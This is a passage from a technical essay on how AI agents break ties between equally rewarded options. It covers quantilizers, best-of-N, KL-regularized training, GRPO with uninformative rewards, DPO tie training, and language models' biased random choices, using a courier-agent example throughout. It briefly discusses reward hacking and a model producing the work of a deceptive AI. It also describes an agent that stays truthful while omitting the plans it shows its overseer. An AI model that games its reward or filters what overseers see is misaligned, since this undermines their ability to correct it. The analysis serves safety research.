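| 0.05 | 20% | 9.1% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 9.1% | 100% | 0% |

Once q falls below 0.11, the agent draws only from the two best plans, and lowering q further can't increase its expected utility. Doing so doesn't change the agent's behaviour under proportional sharing, but it can make the agent far more dangerous under a fixed ranking.

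Proportional sharing provides this extra protection only for exact ties. If the closure were even slightly more likely to succeed than the backup, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would close the road every time, however it broke ties, and only a larger q would prevent that.

### When is quantilizing the best choice?

Carey asks when a designer should prefer a quantilizer to a maximizer or to an agent that just copies people. The analysis writes the performance the designer really wants as U + I, where U is the reward the designer wrote down and I is everything the designer left out. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, and Carey assumes that I averages at least −k across them. In other words, the demonstrators may forget to write down a requirement, but they don't often violate it themselves.

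The best strategy is the one with the highest guaranteed performance across every I that satisfies this assumption. Carey finds that which strategy is best depends on how good or bad the omitted part can be.

| Limits on I | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| It has a maximum but no minimum | Quantilize |
| It has a minimum but no maximum | Maximize U or copy the demonstrations, whichever has the better guarantee |
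| It has neither | Copy the demonstrations |

The last row holds even though a quantilizer departs from the demonstrations only to a limited degree, because it can drop something valuable. Suppose human couriers stay put 4% of the time, usually to help at an accident, with a hidden benefit of 1,000. They close the road 1% of the time, with a hidden cost of 4,000, so the two effects cancel out on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 never stays put and closes the road 2% of the time, for an average hidden loss of 80. If the hidden benefit and cost are unbounded, so is this loss.

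In the first row, if I is never positive, a quantilizer's guaranteed performance is its expected reward minus k/q. Suppose human couriers cause an average hidden loss of at most 0.02, on the same scale as the value of a delivery.

| q | Expected utility | Largest average hidden loss | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.874 | 0.020 | 0.854 |
| 0.96 | 0.910 | 0.021 | 0.889 |
| 0.5 | 0.920 | 0.040 | 0.880 |
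| 0.11 | 0.990 | 0.182 | 0.808 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 2.000 | −1.010 |

The best choice is q = 0.96, which excludes staying put and otherwise leaves the couriers' habits alone. If k were 0.005, the best choice would be q = 0.11, with a guarantee of about 0.945. The right amount of optimization therefore depends on the size of losses that the designer, by assumption, failed to write down. The bottom row applies to an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily. An agent that shares ties proportionally behaves the same at q = 0.01 as at q = 0.11, so its true guarantee is still 0.808.

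Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games with deliberately flawed rewards. In the first, a car between two hills was supposed to reach a finish line quickly but was rewarded for being far to the right, and an agent that maximized this reward stayed on the right-hand hill. In the second, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to travel forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and the maximizer fell over. In the third, a pinball player earned points in the usual way but wasn't supposed to trap the ball between two bumpers, and the maximizer trapped it there.

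The quantilizers learned by imitating the best fraction of the recordings of human play, and they outperformed the maximizers in all three games. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer controlling the hopping robot also did substantially better than an agent that imitated all the recordings, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than such agents. Carey had expected the best results in pinball, the only game where the theory gives a guarantee. The experiments support quantilizing over maximizing a bad reward, but give little reason to prefer it to imitating all the recordings.

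The guarantee is also weaker for an agent that makes many decisions, because the limits on the individual decisions multiply. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose that hiring the backup courier ten days in a row would bankrupt all the other firms. A human courier hires the backup with probability 0.1 each day, so the chance of doing so on all ten days is one in ten billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.11 hires the backup with probability 0.1/0.11 each day, so its chance is 39%.

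If the agent quantilized once over complete ten-day schedules, its chance of bankrupting the other firms would be less than one in a billion. It would also gain less from quantilizing, because it would only select one of the better ten-day schedules that human couriers produce, rather than a good plan every day.

### Where could a trusted base distribution come from?

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems with agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares quantilizing to picking a random apple from a heap. If only one apple in a large heap is rotten, the pick is very likely to be safe, even if nobody has checked it. *Embedded Agency* then asks where trusted distributions are supposed to come from.

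How often a quantilizer picks a rotten apple also depends heavily on the heap. If one apple in a heap of 1,000 is rotten, a random pick is rotten one time in a thousand. If that apple is among the ten that look best, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks it one time in ten. If there are ten rotten apples and they are the ten that look best, it always picks a rotten one.

Human behaviour is the usual suggestion for a base distribution, but records of it are limited. Carey had only 380 pinball games, so the best 1% was about four games. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page on a forum for AI safety and rationality, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

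A base distribution is easier to build with a generative model, a system such as a language model that learns to produce new examples resembling its training data. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) suggests training a model on human writing and then asking it how a good person would carry out a task. The model can propose plans for almost any task without anyone listing them first, and running it again produces another plan.

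The simplest version of a quantilizer, best-of-N, draws N responses from the base distribution and returns the one with the highest reward. Engineers already use it with language models. Best-of-N can return a response only if it is among the N draws, and the chance of drawing a given response at least once is at most N times its base probability. Best-of-N therefore satisfies the quantilizer's guarantee with N in place of 1/q.

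If the courier agent draws two plans and takes the better one, it comes close to quantilizing with q = 0.5. If it takes the first plan drawn when the two tie, it uses the usual road 56% of the time, the side streets 23%, the backup 19% and the closure 2%.

Taking the first tied option works well here because the list is in random order. With a constant utility function and 100 draws, the agent would always take the first plan drawn and so reproduce the base distribution, closing the road 1% of the time. If it sorted the 100 plans alphabetically before choosing, it would close the road whenever they included a closure, which happens 63% of the time.

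*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that best-of-N is the right strategy when the reward model is perfect, but can fail when the model poorly approximates what people want. The paper's remedy is to estimate the reward more pessimistically. A quantilizer makes no such correction and relies on the base distribution alone to keep harmful responses rare.

Jermyn doubts that quantilizing adds much to the underlying model. Any capability it adds comes from selecting unusual responses, which the base distribution gives the least reason to trust. A model asked to write as an excellent biologist might produce that biologist's best idea, but it might also produce the work of a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. The number of draws needed also rises quickly as selection gets stricter, reaching about a thousand to find a response in the best thousandth.

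A commenter replied that quantilizers can be useful without being safer than generative models, because they are meant to be safer than other ways of optimizing. This seems right, but the same commenter raised the more serious problem that the model itself may not be safe. The guarantee is relative to the model, not to the people the model imitates. If people never do something but the model proposes it once in a thousand responses, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could do it 10% of the time.

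Another comment suggests gradually adding the model's outputs to its training data so that its standard of good work improves. But the limits multiply here too. If a model is trained ten times in a row to imitate the better half of its own responses, its responses will come from the best 1/1,024 of the original distribution. The result has the same weak guarantee as a single quantilizer with q = 1/1,024, even though each step looks mild.

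Developers also have commercial reasons to avoid quantilizers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, argues that limiting how hard an agent optimizes would restrict its planning in every situation, even harmless ones. It concludes that the agent would lose too much performance for the method to be a worthwhile safeguard.

### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with a limited description length?

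A more theoretical objection is that a quantilizer is just a maximizer with a limit on the length of its output. On this view, it performs about as well as a maximizer whose chosen plan must have a description of at most log₂(1/q) bits, which is 10 bits when q = 1/1,024.

One half of the argument shows that the maximizer can match the quantilizer. Suppose a fixed program generates a long list of plans that resemble random draws from the base distribution. About one plan in 1,024 will be in the best 1/1,024, so at least one such plan probably appears in the first few thousand entries. We can describe the first such plan by giving the program and the plan's position in the list, which takes a few more than 10 bits on top of the program's length. A maximizer with that many bits in total can choose this plan or a better one.

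The other half shows that the quantilizer can do as well as the maximizer, given an assumption about the base distribution. If shorter plans are more likely, as in AIXI's prior, a 10-bit plan might have a base probability of about 1/1,024. If q is slightly smaller than that probability, the quantilizer would always choose a plan at least as good as the best 10-bit plan. This is worrying because a short description can specify a powerful plan, such as "run this search program and do what it recommends".

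A base distribution of human actions doesn't satisfy this assumption. "Close the road" is a shorter description than "take the usual road unless there are roadworks", but human couriers close the road far less often. Whether a quantilizer is likely to choose a powerful search program depends on how often the people or model behind its base distribution would use one, not on the program's length. The objection is therefore strong for a distribution that favours simplicity, but much weaker for one that reflects ordinary human behaviour. A language model trained on a lot of code could fall in between.

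The argument also compares only the utility of the plans, and two agents with equal utility can do very different amounts of hidden harm. A maximizer with limited output still settles on a single plan. If human couriers used that plan once in a million deliveries, the maximizer would make it a million times as likely, while the quantilizer would make it at most 1,024 times as likely. Still, the objection is right that the utility function has limited influence. The utility function can shift a quantilizer away from its base distribution by at most log₂(1/q) bits, or one bit when q is 0.5. The rest of the agent's behaviour comes from the base distribution or from how the agent breaks ties.

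### Reference policies in reinforcement learning

Developers of language models already use a similar method. In reinforcement learning, they train a model to earn more reward, usually from a proxy that only approximates what people want. They may also penalize the model for moving away from a reference policy, often an earlier version of the same model, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) explains that this makes sense because neither the reference model nor the reward is perfect.

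The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. If π is the model's policy, π_ref the reference policy and r the reward, training aims to maximize

J(π) = E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

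π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*. So the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results.

This policy is the only optimum, so no tie-breaking rule is necessary. Two responses with equal reward keep the same probability ratio as in the reference policy, just as two tied options do under proportional sharing. If the reward is constant, exp(r/β) cancels out and the best policy is the reference policy. A courier agent with a constant reward would close the road 1% of the time, whatever β is. With its original utility function and β = 0.05, it would take the usual road about 40% of the time, the side streets 16%, the backup 40% and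 the closure 4%. As β approaches 0, the chance of a closure approaches 9.1%, the same as for a quantilizer that shares proportionally.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses a similar formula in reverse to search for a model's bad outputs. One version makes outputs exponentially more likely the lower their reward. Another keeps the model's probabilities but discards every output above a reward threshold, which is close to a quantilizer that draws from the worst outputs instead of the best.

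The two methods respond very differently to a large error in the reward. Suppose a faulty estimate gives a reward of 2 to a plan that human couriers use once in a million deliveries. A quantilizer uses only the plan's rank, so with q = 0.5 it chooses the plan at most once in 500,000 deliveries. Under the formula with β = 0.05, the plan's probability relative to the usual road is multiplied by exp((2 − 0.9)/0.05), or about 3.6 billion, so the agent chooses it more than 99.9% of the time. The KL penalty limits how far the agent departs from the reference policy on average, but not how much more likely any single plan can become.

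A designer can recover most of the quantilizer's guarantee by replacing the reward with a rank. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) scores a response by how its reward ranks among the rewards of the reference model's responses. If no rewards tie, the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Z is β · (exp(1/β) − 1). When β is small, no response can then become more than about 1/β times as likely as it was under the reference model. With β = 0.1, the limit is almost exactly 10, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1, and the faulty plan's probability stays below about one in 100,000. A system has to estimate the ranks from a sample, however, and one of the paper's coding experiments used 20 reference responses for each problem, which is too few to identify the best 1%.

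Choosing the strength of the penalty is as hard as choosing q. *MONA* (2025), a paper on agents that earn reward in ways their designers didn't intend, notes that the right strength is difficult to judge, especially if the overseer can't detect such behaviour. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* proposes tuning the balance between the reference model and the reward on a small number of examples with more trustworthy scores. This would help only with mistakes that the better scores can reveal, so it wouldn't help the courier agent if the people assigning those scores also forgot about the other drivers.

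The formula describes the ideal result of training, which a real model only approximates. The penalty is also optional. Without it, a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so nothing in the objective keeps the model near the reference policy.

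## What decides a trained model's behaviour where training did not distinguish the options?

A programmer writes the courier agent's utility function, whereas engineers train a model by showing it examples or rewarding its answers, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. If two sets of weights do equally well in training, the training process is indifferent between them, but the resulting model may have strong preferences about things that made no difference in training.

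Suppose a courier company trains a small model to score routes. The model multiplies a route's speed by one weight and its width by another, then adds the results. In the training examples, speed and width always have the same value, and the correct score equals that value. Any two weights that add up to 1 then fit the data perfectly. A model with weights of 1 and 0 scores routes by speed alone, while one with weights of 0 and 1 scores them by width alone.

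The difference appears when the company uses the model in an old town with fast, narrow lanes. The model that scores by width will rank a lane below any wider road, and no amount of extra speed would change that. The sweetening test would therefore correctly show a preference, even though the training process was indifferent.

The details of training determine which weights the model ends up with. In gradient descent, the standard method, each step changes a weight in proportion to how much that weight affects the error.

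| Training set-up | Share of the score from speed | Share from width |
|---|---|---|
| Both weights start at 0 | 50% | 50% |
| The speed weight starts at 0.6 | 80% | 20% |
| Both start at 0, with width in units half as large | 20% | 80% |
| The same, with an optimizer that moves all weights equally | 33% | 67% |

All four models fit the training data perfectly. An engineer might choose the starting weights, units and optimizer without thinking about roads, but these choices determine how the model treats a narrow lane. A neural network's architecture has a similar effect to the units, because it makes some patterns easier to learn than others.

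### When every answer earns the same reward

Developers often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, a method known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A correct answer usually earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to each problem and compares them with one another:

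advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

GRPO then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (Programs usually add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The group then leaves the model unchanged, except through any penalty for moving away from a reference policy. GRPO gives all the correct answers the same advantage, even if they differ in length or soundness.

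Such ties are common. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports that in one set of training runs with the small model Qwen3-1.7B, 38% of groups were all correct and 25% all wrong, so well over half provided no signal. Filtering the training problems raised the share of mixed groups from 38% to 51% but made no measurable difference to accuracy over eighteen new runs.

A tied group doesn't keep the model's behaviour fixed either. Training on other problems changes the same weights, so the model's answers to the tied problem can drift towards guesswork or become very long. The reward won't correct this until some of the answers are wrong.

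### Rewards from a coin toss

Random rewards produce another kind of tie. If a coin toss decides whether each answer earns 1 or 0, every answer has the same expected reward, 0.5, so every policy is optimal. But some answers in a group will still beat the group's average by luck, so their advantages aren't zero.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained several models this way. They focused mainly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics that solved 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 test before this training. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps under various rewards.

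| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Changing the chance of a reward from 50% to 70%, 30% or 0.1% affected how fast the model learned but led to similar gains. When the chance was zero, the answers in every group tied, so the model didn't change.

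The model also shifted consistently towards writing Python code, which it could not run. Code appeared in 65% of its answers before training and in as many as 95.6% after training with random rewards. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and the others 28%. If both accuracy rates had stayed the same, this shift alone would have added about 10 points to overall accuracy, roughly half the gain.

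In a test of whether writing code really helped, models had to begin every answer by announcing a solution in Python. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 15 points without any training, but Llama3.1-8B-Instruct lost 21.6. Writing code thus helped one model and hurt the other, and a random reward does not depend on whether it helps.

The effect didn't extend to Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, whose accuracy mostly stayed flat or fell under random and incorrect rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the benefit nearly disappeared on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest held after the model's training data ended. Rewards that didn't depend on correct answers changed its accuracy there by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

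### What broke the tie?

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that keeps updates small. For each token, meaning a word or part of a word, the algorithm tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A).

Here A is the answer's advantage, ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. With ε at 0.2, the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of the range. The algorithm therefore stops pushing up the probability of a token in a lucky answer once the token is 1.2 times as likely as before, and stops pushing down the probability of a token in an unlucky answer once it is 0.8 times as likely.

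These limits affect common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, so clipping never stops its rise, because no probability can exceed 1. Clipping still limits large falls, with a lower limit of 0.68. Clipping therefore tilts random pushes up and down, which would otherwise cancel out on average, towards what the model already tends to do.

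When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, neither accuracy nor the use of code rose reliably. However, runs without clipping were very unstable, and some improved by chance. The group offered clipping as a hypothesis in 2025 and presented it as the explanation in a revised version in February 2026.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They trained the same model with random rewards and found that it often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the pushes from the random rewards were at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They also found that clipping made the model's answers more uniform, but greater uniformity didn't always come with greater accuracy.

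Models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family also improved. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training without clipping, before training became unstable and the model's accuracy collapsed. With clipping, it made comparable gains. On harder contest problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress, while the distilled Llama and the larger QwQ-32B improved.

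Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If n answers in a group of G are correct, a perfect reward would give the correct answers a combined lead of n(G − n)/G over the group average. Random rewards remove this whole lead on average, leaving correct answers with no advantage. In a group of sixteen, the expected loss is 4 if eight answers are correct and 1.75 if fourteen are. The calculation can explain why training disturbs a strong model less, but it doesn't explain why the model improves.

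Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to this contamination. According to a later review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a clean test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that spurious rewards activate memorized answers in Qwen2.5, and identifies the layers involved.

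Contamination probably explains part of the original result, but it can't explain gains on new problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found such gains on synthetic arithmetic problems. They used two checkpoints, or saved versions, of one OLMo 2 model. One came from the end of its main training and the other from slightly later, after it had started on a more selective set of texts. They collected a set of answers from each checkpoint and assigned the answers random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on the same answers and rewards, with sixteen runs for each combination of checkpoint and answer set.

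| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Initial accuracy | Average gain (points) | Accuracy in the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of answers. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the starting model. The best runs are the luckiest of sixteen, so the averages are a better guide to what a developer should expect.

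The prompt mattered too. The researchers trained a still later checkpoint on questions made of random tokens, which have no correct answer. When the prompts still included an instruction to solve a maths problem, the checkpoint's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%.

*Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as an open question because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. They all show that the starting model makes a large difference. A developer who trains a model on an uninformative reward therefore can't assume that the model will stay the same or that the changes will cancel out.

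### Training on ties

Developers also train language models on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has picked the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, adjusts the model to favour the chosen answer over the other. It has no way to label a pair as a tie, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar answers.

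Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, including Elliott Thornley, propose tie training in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (2026). Developers take two equally good answers, choose a winner at random, and add the pair to the ordinary training data. They can also include the pair twice, with each answer winning once. The method is intended to stop models from learning to favour features that merely accompany good answers, such as length or agreement with the user.

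Their theorems assume that the model scores an answer by taking a weighted sum of a fixed set of features, and that training changes only the weights. Some features determine how good the answer is, while others are spurious, meaning they only correlate with quality in the training data.

For example, suppose a dispatcher always picks the more reliable of two delivery plans. It is more reliable by 1 point in half the pairs and by 3 points in the rest, and its description is always one sentence longer. As long as the model's scores for the two plans stay close together, DPO approximately solves

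M · θ = (2/β) · m.

Here θ is the change in the weights, m is the average difference in features between winner and loser, M is the average of the products of those differences, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. In effect, training pushes every winner to lead by the same margin. The difference in length is always 1, so a weight on length alone achieves this exactly. The model learns to prefer longer descriptions and gives no weight to reliability, even though the dispatcher never cared about length.

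Now suppose the company adds pairs of equally reliable plans whose descriptions differ by one sentence, and labels one plan in each pair the winner at random. The table gives the solution in multiples of 2/β.

| Share of ties in the data | Weight on reliability | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.02 |

Collecting more of the original pairs wouldn't help, because the first row already shows the result with unlimited data. Moya and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, spurious features almost always receive some weight if they correlate with quality or are more common in winners. They also prove that ties reduce this weight if the tied answers differ in those features.

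Ties have this effect because equality is a stricter condition than inequality. Let r be the weight on reliability and l the weight on length. To rank the original pairs correctly, a model needs only r + l > 0 and 3r + l > 0. The models that meet both conditions fill a large wedge on a graph of r against l. They include one that puts weight only on length, and one that puts a negative weight on length but a larger positive weight on reliability. A tie between equally reliable plans requires l = 0, which is a single line. The models that satisfy all the conditions therefore have l = 0 and r > 0, so they rank plans purely by reliability.

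Random labels push the model towards this equality because DPO's loss rises more when a confident preference is wrong than it falls when the preference is right. If the model favours one of two tied answers by a margin of z, its loss is −log σ(z) when that answer is labelled the winner and −log σ(−z) when it isn't, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A margin of 2 gives losses of 0.13 and 2.13, which average 1.13. A margin of zero gives a loss of 0.69 either way, which is the lowest possible average.

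### Tests on a small network and a language model

Neural networks can change their features as well as their weights, so the theorems don't strictly apply to them. Moya and colleagues therefore trained a small network on data that mixed the two kinds of features. They tested it on pairs in which the spurious features pointed to the wrong answer. Without ties, its accuracy was about 25%, and increasing the training data from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs didn't help. When ties made up 25% of the data, accuracy rose to about 70%.

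They also trained a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to choose between two hotels. A hotel's true quality depended on features such as price, distance and star rating. In training, better hotels also had newer buildings, larger lobbies and more employees, none of which affected quality. The researchers then tested the model with this correlation intact, removed and reversed.

| Training data | Correlation intact | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
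|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| 30% ties with little added contrast | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| 30% informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The informative ties paired hotels of nearly equal quality, one with the best spurious features and the other with the worst. In a separate comparison, a 10% share of ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation by 11.4 points, and a 50% share raised it by 22.3 points. Both the network and hotel experiments used near-ties, so exact equality wasn't necessary.

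The model trained on informative ties scored 87% when the correlation was reversed and 83% when it was removed, which doesn't fit the theory well. If ties only shrank the model's preference for large lobbies and new buildings, reversing the correlation should still hurt it more than removing the correlation. Either the tests differed in difficulty or the ties changed something besides the weights on fixed features. The experiment also used a very small language model and synthetic data, so tie training has not yet been shown to reduce flattery or excessive length in a commercial system.

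### Does tie training merely change the dataset?

Tie training weakens a correlation only by adding data in which it is absent, but developers can add such data without knowing which features are spurious. To break a correlation between hotel quality and lobby size using ordinary preference data, they would have to think of lobby size and then find good hotels with small lobbies. With ties, they need only find pairs of options that are about equally good and label them at random, which weakens the influence of every feature in which the paired options differ. Some developers already collect such pairs but discard them.

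Later methods are designed to use ties more efficiently. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) selects which ties to train on. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) always marks the answer in the less favoured style as the winner of a tie, instead of choosing at random, and gives the ties enough weight to cancel the average difference in style across the data. Developers need to know which style the original data favours to use this method, but not to use random labels.

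A more serious limitation is that somebody has to judge which answers are equally good. Suppose a judge overrates long answers by a fixed amount. A long answer that the judge considers equal to a short one is then worse, and training on that tie teaches the model the judge's bias. Random labels can't correct this, because they make the model indifferent between answers the judge considers equal.

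The courier agent's utility function would be a very bad judge for tie training because it assigns exactly the same value to hiring a backup and closing the road. Training the model on that tie would reduce its concern for other drivers along with its concern for irrelevant details. A judge who objected to road closures would label the same pair as a strict preference for the backup.

### How language models pick between equivalent options

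A model that is indifferent between two answers still has to give one. Software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a language model could in principle make a fair draw. For a fair draw from the numbers 1 to 100, it would need to give each number a probability of 1%.

Current models don't come close to choosing uniformly at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked a model for a uniformly random choice 200 times in each of several formats.

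| Request | Most common answer | Share of answers | Share under a fair draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| A number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
| A letter of the alphabet | G | 47% | 3.8% |
| A coin toss | Heads | 85% | 50% |

When told not to pick its favourite number, 42, the model picked 37 in 52% of its answers. Asked for a number between 1 and 100, five other model families also had favourites: 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025), an earlier comparison, found that the bias also depends on the prompt's language and was weakest in Japanese.

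Some of this bias comes from the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. According to *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), models choose more evenly before those stages. Afterwards, they systematically avoid the first number, the last number and round numbers. The paper suggests that the training data may reflect how people choose numbers, since people also tend to think of 7 as more random than 10. It tested only choices between numbers.

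*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examines how models choose between people. A model forced to choose between a male and a female candidate, for instance, may claim to have chosen at random. To check such claims, the researchers swapped the order of the candidates and recorded how often the model picked the same one again. This would happen about half the time if the model chose at random, never if it always took the first option, and always if it had a fixed favourite. Most scores were above 50%, which suggests a preference for a particular candidate rather than a position in the list. Most models still didn't choose evenly when the researchers explicitly asked for a random answer.

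These habits would matter if the courier agent used a language model to break its ties. If heads meant hiring the backup and tails meant closing the road, a model that answered "heads" 85% of the time would close the road on 15% of deliveries. Swapping the two meanings would raise that to 85%. The agent might instead have ten options numbered from 1 to 10, nine that close the road and one that hires the backup. A model that picked 7 at least 97% of the time would then close the road on at most 3% of deliveries if the backup was number 7, and on at least 97% otherwise.

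*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* recommends drawing the number with an external generator and passing the result to the model. That would make the draw fair, but the chance of a closure would still depend on how many of the listed plans were closures.

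## Can a designer choose a tie-breaking rule that stays safe?

An external random number generator would stop the courier agent from favouring the number 7, but a fair draw is only one of the tie-breaking rules a designer could choose. The table compares five of these rules.

| Rule | What it secures | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Small cost on the unwanted act | The agent avoids that act, however it breaks other ties | A side benefit or an estimation error can outweigh the cost |
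| Secondary criterion | The best of the tied plans by a second measure | The agent searches for extremes of the second measure |
| Default to inaction | No needless side effects | Inaction may not be among the tied options, or may do harm |
| Random draw | No search for extreme plans | The result depends on how options are counted, and rare disasters eventually happen |
| Referral to a person | The person can consider what the utility function omits | Answers take time, and something has to select the plans the person sees |

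A cost on the unwanted act removes the tie. If the courier's employer subtracts 0.001 from the value of closing a road, the closure is worth 0.989 and the agent hires the backup under any tie-breaking rule. But a side benefit of 0.002 would make the agent close the road again. Errors matter too, because the agent may overestimate the unwanted act and underestimate the alternative. If b is the side benefit and each estimate can be wrong by up to e, a cost c is certain to deter the agent only if

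c > b + 2e.

With estimates accurate to within 0.005, the cost would have to exceed 0.01 even if closing the road brought no benefit.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves a similar result for an agent that should wait for a person's approval, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects. If Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the margins that protect these three requirements, the chance of violating any of them in a single decision is at most

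(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × error in the learned goals).

If both errors are 0.01, margins of 10 limit the chance to 1.5%. Margins of 0.1 give a limit of 150%, which guarantees nothing. A penalty can therefore be small compared with the value of the task, but it must be large compared with the agent's errors. It also covers only the acts the designer described, so an agent with a penalty for putting up barriers might park a van across the road instead.

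A designer who makes inaction the default has to say what counts as doing nothing. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* compares each action with an imaginary one that leaves the world exactly as it is, and penalizes changes in what the agent could still achieve. If the agent is driving a speeding van, this works better than an instruction to do nothing, because failing to brake would cause a large change. But it could give the agent a reason to interfere with changes that people want. If roadworks were about to limit the agent's options, stopping them could reduce the penalty.

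A designer can break ties at random without measuring harm, but the chance of a disaster grows with each draw. If one tied plan in a thousand is disastrous, a thousand independent draws have a 63% chance of including at least one disaster. A fixed rule always makes the same choice from the same options, so an engineer can check that choice once.

Referral lets the courier's employer see the road closure and reject it. Carey objected that an agent might have to ask constantly. Also, if a million plans are tied, nobody can read them all, so the agent has to select perhaps ten to show, and it needs another tie-breaking rule to select them. If it shows the first ten alphabetically, all of them might close a road. The truthfulness requirement in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* wouldn't prevent this, because it requires only that the agent's statements be true. An agent can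 meet it while leaving plans out or saying nothing at all.

### A second thing to maximize

A secondary criterion never overrides the main goal, so adding one appears to have no downside. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents learning algorithms that work this way. The algorithms maximize one reward, then maximize a second without giving up any of the first, and so on down a ranked list.

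Breaking ties with a second measure is risky because the agent optimizes that measure as thoroughly as the first. Suppose a million plans tie on punctuality and the courier agent takes the cheapest. If the plans' costs follow a bell curve with an average of $50 and a standard deviation of $10, a plan chosen uniformly at random will cost $50 on average. The cheapest of a thousand plans would cost about $18, and the cheapest of a million about $1. A plan that cheap probably shifts its costs to somebody else, for example by blocking a road instead of paying a second courier. The agent would choose that plan about once in a million deliveries if it chose at random, but it chooses it every time when it breaks ties by cost.

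Relaxing the main goal makes this worse, because the secondary criterion then has more plans to search and can find a more extreme one.

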